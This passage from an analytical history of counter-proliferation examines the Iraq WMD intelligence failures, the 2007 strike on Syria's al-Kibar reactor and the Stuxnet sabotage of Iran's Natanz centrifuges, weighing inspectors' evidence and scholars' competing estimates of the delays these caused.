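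Specialists at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories had long experience with centrifuges, objected because the tubes were too narrow for an efficient rotor and their walls were too thick. But the tubes matched the casing of an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq had been making for years from the same alloy. The reason for the exact dimensions came out after the invasion. The rockets were inaccurate, and Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications in the hope of improving them.

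The State Department's analysts sided with the Energy specialists. They added that the Iraqis were buying the tubes in very large quantities, had tested them in ways that did not suggest centrifuges, and had taken unusually little care to hide the purchase. The CIA had judged the same procurement effort to be secretive.

In the October estimate most agencies nevertheless treated the tubes, together with purchases of magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, as compelling evidence of a revived enrichment program. According to the presidential commission's findings, reprinted in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005), the nuclear judgment rested mainly on the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. A reader who counted agencies would have seen broad support for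 the conclusion and missed that the most expert agency in the majority did not accept the main reason for it.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and investigated the tubes at the rocket factories. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes were probably for rockets and that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. The invasion began about two weeks later.

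### Curveball

The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in trucks rested mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer who reached Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped design mobile plants for making them. The Germans passed summaries to the DIA, which gave him the code name Curveball and sent American agencies about 100 reports based on his statements. The DIA officers who handled the reports did not try to check whether he was reliable, and American intelligence officers could not question him directly until after the invasion.

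An American official who met the informant briefly in 2000 doubted him, and German officers described him as unstable. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the trucks took out of their building, but analysts suspected that the Iraqis had put it up to fool satellites. Other informants appeared to confirm his story. The DIA had identified one of them as a fabricator in May 2002, but his report stayed in circulation.

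In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies stated flatly that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological agents, and that within three to six months these could probably produce as much as Iraq had made before the 1991 war. Secretary of State Colin Powell described these facilities to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. After the invasion, American forces found two odd trailers, and the CIA and DIA published a paper identifying them as the mobile facilities. Later investigators concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004, and in 2011 he admitted that he had invented the story.

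The two cases failed for different reasons. The tubes were real and the dispute was over their purpose, so experts could and did get the answer right without leaving Washington. Nobody could have settled Curveball's story that way, because there was nothing to examine except what he said.

### What the searchers found after the invasion

After Saddam fell, the defense secretary and the CIA director set up the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. It had free access to the country, captured documents and imprisoned officials. In October 2003 David Kay, its first head, reported finding remnants of programs, including a hidden network of laboratories, but no weapons or evidence of ongoing production, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, took over and published a report of about 1,000 pages in September 2004.

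His conclusions, set beside the estimate of October 2002, show that the agencies were right about only one of the four kinds of weapon:

| Subject | The agencies' judgment in October 2002 | What Duelfer reported in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding the program | The program ended in 1991, and Iraq's ability to restart it decayed from then on |
| Chemical | Iraq was producing again and probably held 100 to 500 tons of agents | Iraq destroyed its stockpile after the 1991 war |
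| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants | Iraq destroyed its stockpile, and no mobile plants turned up |
| Missiles | Iraq was exceeding the UN's range limit of 150 kilometers | Iraq was indeed working on longer ranges |

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapon design since 1991. It also found no sign of the equipment that a revived program would need to cast bomb cores. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Duelfer told the Senate that he could not entirely rule out leftover stocks but did not believe any existed. The White House treated the search as over in January 2005.

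Duelfer also found that Saddam wanted to recover the ability to make such weapons once sanctions ended, and some supporters of the war conclude that the invasion prevented a later program. It may have, but Duelfer found no written plan for a revival, and sanctions were still in force in 2003. An attacker can always claim to have prevented something that the target had not yet begun, and estimating the delay requires guessing when sanctions would have collapsed. The war had killed more than 1,000 American troops by the time the report appeared (Los Angeles Times, 2004), and far more Iraqis.

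### Why the agencies were wrong

The Senate intelligence committee published the first big American inquiry in July 2004. It found that analysts had shared a presumption that Iraq was armed and had read ambiguous evidence to fit it. It also found that they had built new assessments on old ones without carrying over the doubts, which it called layering. If a conclusion depends on three judgments, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is only about 51 percent. A reader who sees "probably" at each step may still come away almost certain of the conclusion.

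The committee also found that the CIA had no sources of its own reporting on Iraq's weapons programs from inside the country after 1998. The agencies had relied on UNSCOM's inspectors there, and nobody had replaced them. In PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004), Duelfer similarly blamed a shortage of "ground truth".

President Bush appointed his own commission, the WMD Commission, under Laurence Silberman, a retired judge, and the former senator Charles Robb. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments. The commission blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis was assumption. RFE/RL reported that Silberman, at the press conference, traced the error to assumptions from the 1991 war and a lack of new information.

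Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, published in July 2004, drew the connection with 1991 most directly. Its members thought that overreaction to earlier mistakes had coloured the assessments. British analysts had once underestimated Iraq, so they leaned towards the worst case, and their worst-case estimates lost their caveats as they were repeated in later papers and became the accepted view. The review also cast doubt on a high proportion of Britain's human sources in Iraq.

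Iraq's deception made all this worse. It had lied to inspectors for years, and analysts took each new evasion as proof that it was hiding weapons. They had trouble imagining that it might have other reasons to hide things, such as protecting its leader from assassination or covering up past lies. Hussein Kamal, who defected in 1995, helped to expose how much Iraq had concealed about its past programs, and Western governments made much use of that testimony. They largely ignored his statement to inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons.

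Robert Jervis, a Columbia University political scientist who studied the failure for the CIA, partly defends the analysts. He considers their conclusion plausible because Saddam had used chemical weapons, had come close to building a nuclear bomb, and was giving up billions in oil revenue rather than satisfy the inspectors, which made little sense if he had nothing to hide. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis argues that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. He faults the analysts for paying little attention to missing evidence. If Iraq had been running large programs, more people should have been talking about them. But the analysts expected a well-hidden program to leave few traces, so they did not count the absence of traces as evidence against one.

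Duelfer reported that Saddam thought such weapons had saved his regime several times. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives and that missiles had broken Tehran's will, according to passages reprinted in Emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009). After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had feared exposing Iraq's weakness to Iran. On this account, he wanted the UN to believe that he had disarmed and Iran to remain unsure.

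The bluffing explanation depends heavily on what a prisoner said afterwards, and it fits badly with Iraq's public declaration in December 2002 that it had no such weapons. Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Iraqi leaders were mostly not bluffing. They feared that admitting past cheating would bring more punishment, and they struggled to make their own officials cooperate with the inspectors. Her account explains Iraq's clumsy mixture of cooperation and obstruction better than a deliberate bluff does, though Saddam could have had both motives.

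### The charge of politicization

The Senate committee and the WMD Commission both investigated whether the Bush administration had pushed the agencies towards the answer it wanted, as many critics of the war believe. Both reported finding no evidence that analysts had changed their judgments under pressure. Butler found no deliberate distortion in Britain either.

These findings are narrower than they seem. As Time's *No Holds Barred* pointed out, the commission had no mandate to examine how the administration used the intelligence, and it left open whether officials had exaggerated it. Paul Pillar, then the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East, has also argued that pressure on analysts rarely comes as an order. Analysts knew which papers the White House would welcome and which it would send back with questions. An inquiry that asks people whether anyone made them change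 their minds will not detect this kind of pressure.

Three days after the classified estimate, the CIA director released a public paper. Its key judgments were almost identical, the Senate committee found in *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, but it left out some of the hedging and mentioned disagreement over the tubes without revealing that the doubters included the government's centrifuge experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington research institute, noted that senior officials had made claims about Iraq's supposed links to al-Qaeda without the support of their own agencies. The CIA had found no formal relationship between the two.

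Jervis doubts that political pressure caused the basic error, because the administration also pressed analysts hard to tie Iraq to al-Qaeda and they refused. He thinks they agreed with the administration about weapons because they already believed Iraq had them. French and German intelligence also thought Iraq probably had some such weapons, although their governments opposed the war. Pressure probably didn't create the belief, then, but it may have made the analysts more certain. Their judgment about Iraq's nuclear program hardened between December 2000 and October 2002 because of some tubes whose purpose was disputed, at a time when everyone in Washington knew that the president was considering an invasion.

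Congress, not the White House, asked for the estimate, and it did so after the administration had begun making its case for war. A more careful estimate might have changed some votes in Congress, but it probably would not have changed the president's mind.

### What inspectors knew that the agencies did not

Within twelve years, the same agencies underestimated a large nuclear program in Iraq and then wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding one. After the surprise of 1991, analysts concluded that a lack of evidence from Iraq meant little, so they discounted it later, when there was no program to find.

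Inspectors were the best source in both cases, but only when they could go where they liked. Before 1991 the IAEA was confined to declared sites and missed the nuclear program as completely as the CIA did. Once it had wider powers, its teams took only months to find the program that satellites had missed for a decade. In early 2003 they needed less than four months to see that the nuclear evidence was proving unreliable. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, was less definite. He reported no weapons stockpiles but said that Iraq had still not accounted for large quantities of old material.

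Inspectors cannot prove that a country has no hidden weapons program. ElBaradei asked for a few more months, which would have reduced the doubt but not removed it. On 16 March 2003, four days before the invasion, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, arguing that the IAEA had consistently missed what Saddam was doing.

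## The 2007 strike on Syria's reactor

In April 2007, the head of the Mossad, Meir Dagan, brought the White House photographs of the inside of an unfinished nuclear reactor in Syria. The reactor was at al-Kibar, in the desert beside the Euphrates near the city of Deir ez-Zor. Syria was a member of the NPT and had not told the IAEA about the reactor.

### The reactor and its North Korean model

The reactor used gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons. Graphite absorbs few neutrons, so such a reactor can run on natural, unenriched uranium and still make plutonium efficiently. North Korea obtained plutonium for its first bombs from a reactor of this type at Yongbyon, and American officials said in 2008 that no other country had built one in 35 years. Michigan Public (2008) broadcast part of a video in which the officials compared the two reactors, whose tops had a similar arrangement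 of vertical tube openings.

U.S. officials estimated that North Korea and Syria had been cooperating on nuclear work since about 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. They also showed a photograph, taken in Syria, of Chon Chibu, who ran the fuel plant at Yongbyon, with Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. Cargo most likely meant for the reactor had arrived from North Korea in 2006.

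Analysts usually assume that al-Kibar was the same size as the Yongbyon reactor, which produces about 25 megawatts of heat. Such a reactor makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, so 300 days at full power would yield about 6.75 kilograms, a little less than the IAEA's significant quantity. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, estimated that the reactor could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

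Al-Kibar had no inspectors, and Syria made the fuel itself, so Reiter's main argument about the Osirak raid does not apply here.

### How Israel and the United States found it

American agencies had been collecting information on the North Korean link since 2001, about when construction began, but did not conclude that the building was a reactor until the spring of 2007. Satellites had photographed it well before then, but the builders had disguised its shape with curtain walls and a false roof, and a reactor that has not started up gives off no heat. Syria was therefore able to keep a large and usually conspicuous type of plant secret until it was nearly finished.

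Photographs taken inside the disguised building showed that it held a reactor. Accounts of how Israel got them conflict. Der Spiegel reported in 2009 that Mossad agents had copied them from a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel in late 2006. David Makovsky wrote in *The Silent Strike* (The New Yorker, 2012) that the agents had broken into Othman's home in Vienna in March 2007. Both versions rely on unnamed officials. The photographs were much better evidence than the aluminum tubes the United States had relied on in Iraq, because a reactor core has hardly any other use.

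### Why Bush refused to strike

According to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear security, American intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor under construction and medium confidence that North Koreans had helped build it. The Jerusalem Post reported that the agencies had high confidence in the broader claim that North Korea had aided Syria's nuclear program. But they had only low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. The reactor was unsuited to research or to generating electricity, which left few peaceful explanations, but nobody had found a reprocessing plant.

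"Low confidence" meant that the evidence was thin, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a weapons program was unlikely. Syria would not have needed a reprocessing plant until the reactor had run for months and the spent fuel had cooled, so the lack of one in 2007 was weak evidence against a weapons program.

President George W. Bush describes his decision in *Decision Points* (2010). Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, asked him to bomb the building. Bush considered an air strike and a covert raid, but decided to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it under IAEA supervision, backed by the threat of force. He told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies called the project a weapons program. Olmert replied that he found the strategy very disturbing.

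Vice President Dick Cheney had argued for an American strike. He recalls in his memoir *In My Time* (2011) that Bush asked a meeting whether anyone agreed with the vice president, and no one raised a hand. Cheney thought the bad intelligence about Iraq's weapons had made the others too cautious. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Defense Secretary Robert Gates also wrote in their memoirs that they had opposed a strike.

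Bush's condition fits Cheney's explanation, since a president who had invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist would want his agencies' explicit backing the next time. But the United States also had more than 150,000 troops in Iraq, next door to Syria, and Israel had fought a war in Lebanon the summer before. These were good reasons for caution even with perfect intelligence. Cheney was also writing to defend his side of an argument he had lost. The memoirs show that the 2003 intelligence failure mattered, but not that Bush would have ordered the strike without it.

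### The strike and the silence

Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli F-15s and F-16s destroyed the reactor. An American intelligence official later said that Israel had acted "without a green light from us" (The Washington Times, 2008).

Israel said nothing about the target. Bush writes that he wanted to reveal the operation, but Olmert asked for secrecy to avoid cornering Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and forcing him to retaliate. Syria first announced that its air defenses had driven off Israeli aircraft, and Assad later told the BBC that the aircraft had hit an unused military building. Syrian crews cleared the ruins within weeks, then put up a new building on the spot. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, now thinks it "very possible" that the Syrians also set off explosions there to hinder an investigation (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear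 reactor was almost complete*).

The United States kept quiet for seven months, then published its findings in April 2008. Officials told The Washington Times' *Nuclear disclosure* (2008) that it did so because of pressure from Congress and rising tension in the Middle East. Congressional aides suspected another motive, to get the news out before it could damage the nuclear talks with North Korea. The White House said in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) that there was good reason to believe the reactor "was not intended for peaceful purposes". This was firmer than the agencies' low confidence in a weapons program might suggest. Syria answered by pointing to what Washington had said about Iraq. Israel officially admitted the raid in March 2018.

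### What inspectors learned from 2008 to 2026

Syria let IAEA inspectors visit al-Kibar once, in June 2008. They found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli bombs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. But the uranium in munitions is normally depleted, meaning that most of its uranium-235 has been removed. Syria had also bought pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite and barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. It said these purchases were for civilian use, but the IAEA (2010) judged that all of them could have served a reactor.

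In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. In June its board found Syria in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which took no action. In its resolution, the board complained that Syria had refused to discuss the site seriously since the 2008 visit (IAEA, 2011).

Inspectors made little progress until 2024, when Assad's government let them take samples at three locations connected with the reactor. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that they found many particles of processed natural uranium at one location, some of which suggested that ore concentrate had been converted into uranium oxide. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government gave inspectors unrestricted access in June 2025.

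On 17 July 2026 Syria told the IAEA about a site it had never declared. Grossi said inspectors had to break through walls to reach its contents, according to Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear configurat să producă arme*. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, reports that 55 tonnes of this were in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes of fuel, so the Syrians had apparently made enough for a full first load. Inspectors also visited a store of graphite and saw excavators uncover the reactor's cooling system.

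The IAEA's confidential report also described a location meant partly for "planned reprocessing activities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The missing reprocessing plant was the main reason for the agencies' low confidence in 2007, so this finding makes a weapons purpose more likely, though the IAEA has not said that Syria ever operated such a plant. In Murphy's *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026), Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at making weapons material, but said that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

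The board ended the non-compliance finding on 9 September 2026. Britain's representative still wanted to know where the uranium had come from. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, said the full extent of the reprocessing project and of North Korea's help remained unknown.

### Why no restart is known

Nobody has published evidence that Syria tried to build a second reactor. The lack of evidence is more convincing since 2024, because the new government has opened sites and has no reason to protect Assad's secrets. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the research and storage sites left after the strike were mostly inactive. Still, 73 tonnes of uranium stayed hidden from inspectors for almost two decades, so inspectors could also have missed a small project.

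The civil war is the easiest explanation to test, because its start in 2011 can be compared with the time needed to build a reactor. Al-Kibar took about six years to build, so a replacement begun immediately after the strike, at the same pace, would have been finished in 2013, in the middle of the war. The war can therefore explain why Syria never completed a second reactor, but not why it apparently did not start one between September 2007 and early 2011.

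Israel's silence does not explain well why Syria didn't rebuild in those years either. It may have helped Assad avoid retaliating, since he could deny that he had lost anything important. But a leader who feels no public pressure to retaliate can still rebuild in secret. Washington also ended the secrecy in April 2008, and Syria did not restart the program in the three years before the war.

The other two explanations are that one building held most of the program and that Syria depended on a foreign supplier. The 2026 finds weaken the first, at least in its simple form, because the fuel and a stock of graphite survived the bombing, much as Iraq's French fuel survived the raid on Osirak. Syria lost the reactor itself, which it had probably needed North Korea to build. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, since the loss of one building would have mattered less if Syrian engineers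 could have built another reactor alone.

Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis that attacks discourage states with little nuclear infrastructure fits Syria, but so do the explanations based on the supplier and the single building. Assad may also have feared a second raid. To distinguish between these explanations, historians would need to know whether Assad asked North Korea for a replacement reactor and what answer he got. North Korea promised in October 2007 not to pass on nuclear technology, but it had made similar commitments before and helped Syria anyway. Grossi said in September 2026 that he had no mandate to investigate the North Korean connection further.

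Because of the same gaps, no one can say how many years the strike delayed a Syrian bomb. If the reactor had started in early 2008, it could have made 8 kilograms of plutonium by about early 2009. Syria would then have needed a working reprocessing plant and a bomb design, and nobody has shown that it had either. If getting them had taken until the mid-2010s, the civil war might have stopped the program without an Israeli strike. The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Syria and Iraq, captured the area around al-Kibar in 2014.

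## Stuxnet and the covert campaign against Iran, 2007 to 2021

In 2007, the year Israel bombed Syria's reactor, a computer program that security researchers later named Stuxnet was already attacking centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The first centrifuges had started up that February in underground halls at the site, in central Iran. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the program together, partly because Washington wanted to give Israel an alternative to bombing. Neither government has confirmed this.

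IAEA inspectors visited Natanz before, during and after the attack, counting the centrifuges and measuring the uranium. The physical effects are therefore easier to assess than those of the raids on Iraq and Syria, although people still disagree about how much time Iran lost.

### How Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges

Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, is based on a European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole in the 1970s and later sold. It broke often, and officials close to the IAEA said that up to a tenth of the machines could fail in a year. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Iran could tolerate these failures because it built centrifuges faster than they broke. Iran had also installed a protection system at the plant that shuts off a failing machine while the rest of the cascade keeps running.

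These arrangements let the attacker hide extra breakages among the ordinary ones, but they also limited the damage because the plant's engineers were used to replacing machines.

The control computers at Natanz were not connected to the internet. Stuxnet reached them on laptops and memory sticks, probably through outside contractors who did not know they were carrying it. Symantec, an American security company, found that the earlier of Stuxnet's two main versions was in operation between 2007 and 2009, with signs of activity as far back as 2005. The oldest known copy of the later version dates from 2009.

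The early version of Stuxnet interfered with valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges and strained the rotors. It recorded normal readings beforehand and played them back to the operators during the attack. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from the Institute for Science and International Security, notes that this version attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a unit. Attacking all of them might have made the operators suspicious.

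The later version made the rotors spin too fast and, some weeks later, slowed them down. According to Langner, most accounts wrongly say that this version also replayed recorded readings. Replaying them was unnecessary because a centrifuge's speed normally stays constant and the control room kept seeing the last normal value.

The later version could also copy itself between computers, which the early one could hardly do. This probably helped it get into Natanz, but it also spread to about 100,000 computers around the world. A small antivirus company in Belarus found it in 2010. By then the attackers could not have stopped it, because the code could not remove itself from equipment it had already infected.

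Langner thinks the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once and chose not to. Sudden destruction on that scale would have shown Iran's engineers that they were under attack. If machines kept wearing out early for no visible reason, the engineers would blame their own work. Even the loss of every running machine would not have ended the program, because in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had about 5,000 more in reserve.

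### What the inspectors counted

By November 2009 Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges at Natanz, in three units called A24, A26 and A28. The problems showed up mainly in A26. The number of its 18 cascades enriching uranium fell from 12 in June 2009 to six in November, when the other 12 were under vacuum without uranium. The IAEA (2010) reported that some centrifuges in 11 of the cascades had been disconnected by 31 January 2010.

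*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimated from these reports that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. About 5,900 centrifuges were spinning in November 2009. At a failure rate of 10 percent a year, Iran would have lost roughly 150 of them in three months, so a loss of 1,000 was far outside the normal range.

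The plant's output did not fall with the number of working machines:

| Date of count | Cascades enriching | Centrifuges enriching | Enriched uranium per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 30 | 4,920 | about 85 kg |
| November 2009 | 24 | 3,936 | about 85 kg |
| January 2010 | 23 | 3,772 | about 85 kg |
| May 2010 | 24 | 3,936 | 120 kg |
| August 2010 | 23 | 3,772 | 116 kg |
| November 2010 | 29 | 4,816 | 133 kg |

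The output figures are weights of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes through the centrifuges. Those for 2010 come from Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, and each covers roughly the three months before the count. The figure of 85 kilograms is a rough average for the period from late 2008 to January 2010, calculated from Iran's running totals. Output varied somewhat during that period, since Albright and his colleagues say it had already risen significantly between November 2009 and February 2010.

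Iran was making more enriched uranium in the spring of 2010, with about 3,900 centrifuges, than it had a year earlier with 4,900. The attack may still have hurt production. Output remained far below the IR-1 centrifuge's design capacity, and during 2010 Iran needed more gas to produce each kilogram of enriched uranium. In the autumn, output per machine seems to have dropped by about a tenth. That figure is uncertain because about 1,000 of the machines had started enriching at an unknown point in the period and may have contributed little.

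In mid-November 2010 all enrichment at the plant stopped for up to a week. Iran gave no reason. Stuxnet may have caused the stoppage, or the engineers may have shut the plant down to remove the worm from their computers, since it was public knowledge by then.

In February 2010, just after the losses in A26, Iran began enriching uranium to almost 20 percent at a much smaller plant at Natanz, officially to fuel a research reactor in Tehran. The plant used two cascades and had made about 33 kilograms by November. Enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapon-grade, so anyone watching only the larger plant missed the more important change.

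### Whether Stuxnet caused the losses

The code itself is the best evidence that Stuxnet was written for Natanz. The normal motor speed it specifies is almost exactly that of the IR-1 centrifuge, and its highest speed is close to the point at which the rotor would fly apart. Iran also partly confirmed the attack. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that enemies had used software to cause problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges. A few days earlier, the head of the atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, had said that a virus had arrived more than a year before but that his staff had stopped it from doing harm. Salehi's date fits the breakages in A26, but his claim that there was no harm is inconsistent with both the inspectors' counts and Ahmadinejad's statement.

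Bad workmanship could also explain why so many centrifuges broke. Albright and his colleagues considered whether A26 had received a poor batch, but some of its machines had been running since 2008, and it would be odd for faulty ones to last that long and then fail together. The neighbouring unit, A24, ran well throughout, perhaps because Stuxnet never reached it or because Iran replaced that unit's broken machines first.

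Stuxnet probably broke most of the 1,000 centrifuges, but the evidence is circumstantial. Nobody outside Iran has established that the plant used the exact equipment Stuxnet looked for, and Langner points out that no one knows how many controllers it infected. Other sabotage was also under way. In January 2010 The New York Times reported that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with power units that Iran bought in Turkey for its centrifuges.

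### How much time Iran lost

American officials told Sanger that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Langner also estimated two years, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that Stuxnet did not significantly reduce Iran's output of enriched uranium. The officials had access to secret intelligence, but they were praising their own government's operation.

In February 2011, Dawn reported, Albright's group concluded that the attack had delayed the expansion of Natanz and used up scarce replacement machines, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. The inspectors' counts support both parts of this conclusion. Iran had slightly fewer centrifuges enriching in November 2010 than in June 2009, so by this measure it lost about 17 months of growth, which is close to the officials' estimate. But the number was already falling by August 2009, months before Iran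 removed the 1,000 machines, and nobody has shown that Stuxnet caused the earlier decline.

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, judged Stuxnet by its effect on the rate of enrichment. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, he wrote that it produced "only a temporary slow-down" at best, and he contrasted this with the large effort the attack had required. Langner's analysis supports him on the effort. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of a secret plant, and Langner is sure that they tested the code on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, which few governments could do. In the abstract of a later talk at the Hertie School in Berlin, Lindsay described Stuxnet as part of two decades of covert campaigns. If he is right, Stuxnet should not be judged only by the number of centrifuges broken in one winter.

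Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, argued that Iran may have gained more than it lost from Stuxnet. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she called the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and the attack badly timed. According to Firstpost, she relied on the number of centrifuges operating at Natanz, which grew steadily after the attack. That is true if the count starts in early 2010, but if it starts in June 2009, the number fell by almost a quarter before recovering. With the earlier start, her measure shows the same lost growth that impressed Albright.

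Her point about timing is stronger. Iran was not about to make weapon-grade uranium in 2009 or 2010. If it had been, a sudden loss of centrifuges could have given other governments time to respond. Because the attack came early, Iran could replace the machines without hurry and learn how attackers were getting in. This conflicts with Kreps and Fuhrmann's finding that attacks work best well before a bomb is near. But they mainly studied attacks on buildings that take years to replace, whereas Iran could replace an IR-1 centrifuge in weeks from its own stores.

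All these estimates measure centrifuges or uranium, but measuring the delay to a bomb requires knowing when Iran would have built one without the sabotage. By the end of October 2010 Iran had made 3,183 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas. It contained about 75 kilograms of uranium-235, three times the IAEA's significant quantity, and would have been enough for about two bombs after the losses of further enrichment. American intelligence believed that Iran had stopped designing weapons in 2003 and had not decided to start again. On that view, the timing of a bomb depended on a political decision, and breaking centrifuges could not have delayed the bomb by a definite number of months. Stuxnet did increase the time Iran would have needed to produce weapons material if it chose to.

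Stuxnet may also have bought time by keeping Israel from bombing Iran's nuclear plants, which Sanger describes as one of its purposes. Israel did not bomb the plants until 2025, but its leaders had other reasons to hold back, including American opposition, and it is impossible to isolate Stuxnet's effect.

### The first killings of scientists

While Stuxnet was active, assassins were also killing Iranian scientists. In January 2010 a bomb killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, a physicist at the University of Tehran. On 29 November that year, the day Ahmadinejad admitted the damage to the centrifuges, attackers on motorcycles killed the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari and wounded his colleague Fereydoon Abbasi. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011, and in January 2012 a bomb fixed to a car killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a manager at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. The United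 States denied any part in Roshan's death, and Israel usually declined to comment.

The killings removed people whose knowledge was partly unwritten, and they may have frightened others away from the program. Nobody has measured either effect, but Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. By 2010 enrichment in Iran was an industrial operation with many trained engineers, so losing four specialists was unlikely to stop it. Their deaths would have mattered more to weapons design, which fewer people understood, but American intelligence thought Iran had suspended that work.

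Abbasi recovered and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation within three months. In September 2012 he told the IAEA's annual conference that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. Iranian officials had already accused inspectors of passing on scientists' names. They produced no proof, but the sabotage and killings gave them an argument for limiting inspectors' access.

### What the 2015 agreement did to the same program

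No nuclear scientists are known to have been killed for almost nine years after January 2012. During that time Iran negotiated with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, and agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. An interim deal reached in November 2013 took effect on 20 January 2014, with inspectors checking that Iran kept to it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2014). The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was reached in July 2015 and took effect in January 2016.

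The effects on the equipment and material that Stuxnet had been meant to hold back were much larger:

| | During Stuxnet, 2009 to 2010 | Under the agreement, from January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges taken out of use | about 1,000, soon replaced | about 13,000, stored under IAEA seal |
| Low-enriched uranium | the stock kept growing | a limit of 300 kg; about 11 tonnes went to Russia |
| Highest enrichment | rose to almost 20 percent | a limit of 3.67 percent |
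| Inspections | regular visits to declared sites | daily access to Natanz, and the right to ask for access elsewhere |

Before the interim deal, the Obama administration estimated that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. Under the agreement it would have needed about a year. That year would have begun only when Iran decided to make a bomb, so it is not a counterfactual delay. But it would have given other governments more time to notice and react, and the inspectors made them more likely to notice.

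Opponents of the agreement, above all the Israeli government, objected that most of the restrictions would expire after 10 to 15 years and that Iran kept its engineers and its knowledge. They were also right that Iran had only stored its surplus centrifuges and could reinstall them, unlike IR-1s destroyed by broken rotors.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and brought back the sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. The limits on the stock and on enrichment had held for about three and a half years, longer than any serious estimate of the delay from Stuxnet, but they depended on a deal that one American president could end. This comparison may understate the effect of sabotage. Iran negotiated mainly because sanctions had cut its oil income, but covert attacks may have added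 to the pressure. If Stuxnet helped to hold off an Israeli air strike, it also helped to leave time for the talks.

### Explosions at Natanz and the move to 60 percent

Visible sabotage resumed once the agreement was collapsing. On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled newer centrifuges that enrich several times faster than the IR-1. Iranian officials called it sabotage and admitted that it would slow production. In September Salehi announced that Iran would build a replacement inside the mountains near Natanz. The explosion had delayed Iran by some months, perhaps more, but it had also given Iran a reason to move the work somewhere bombs could hardly reach.

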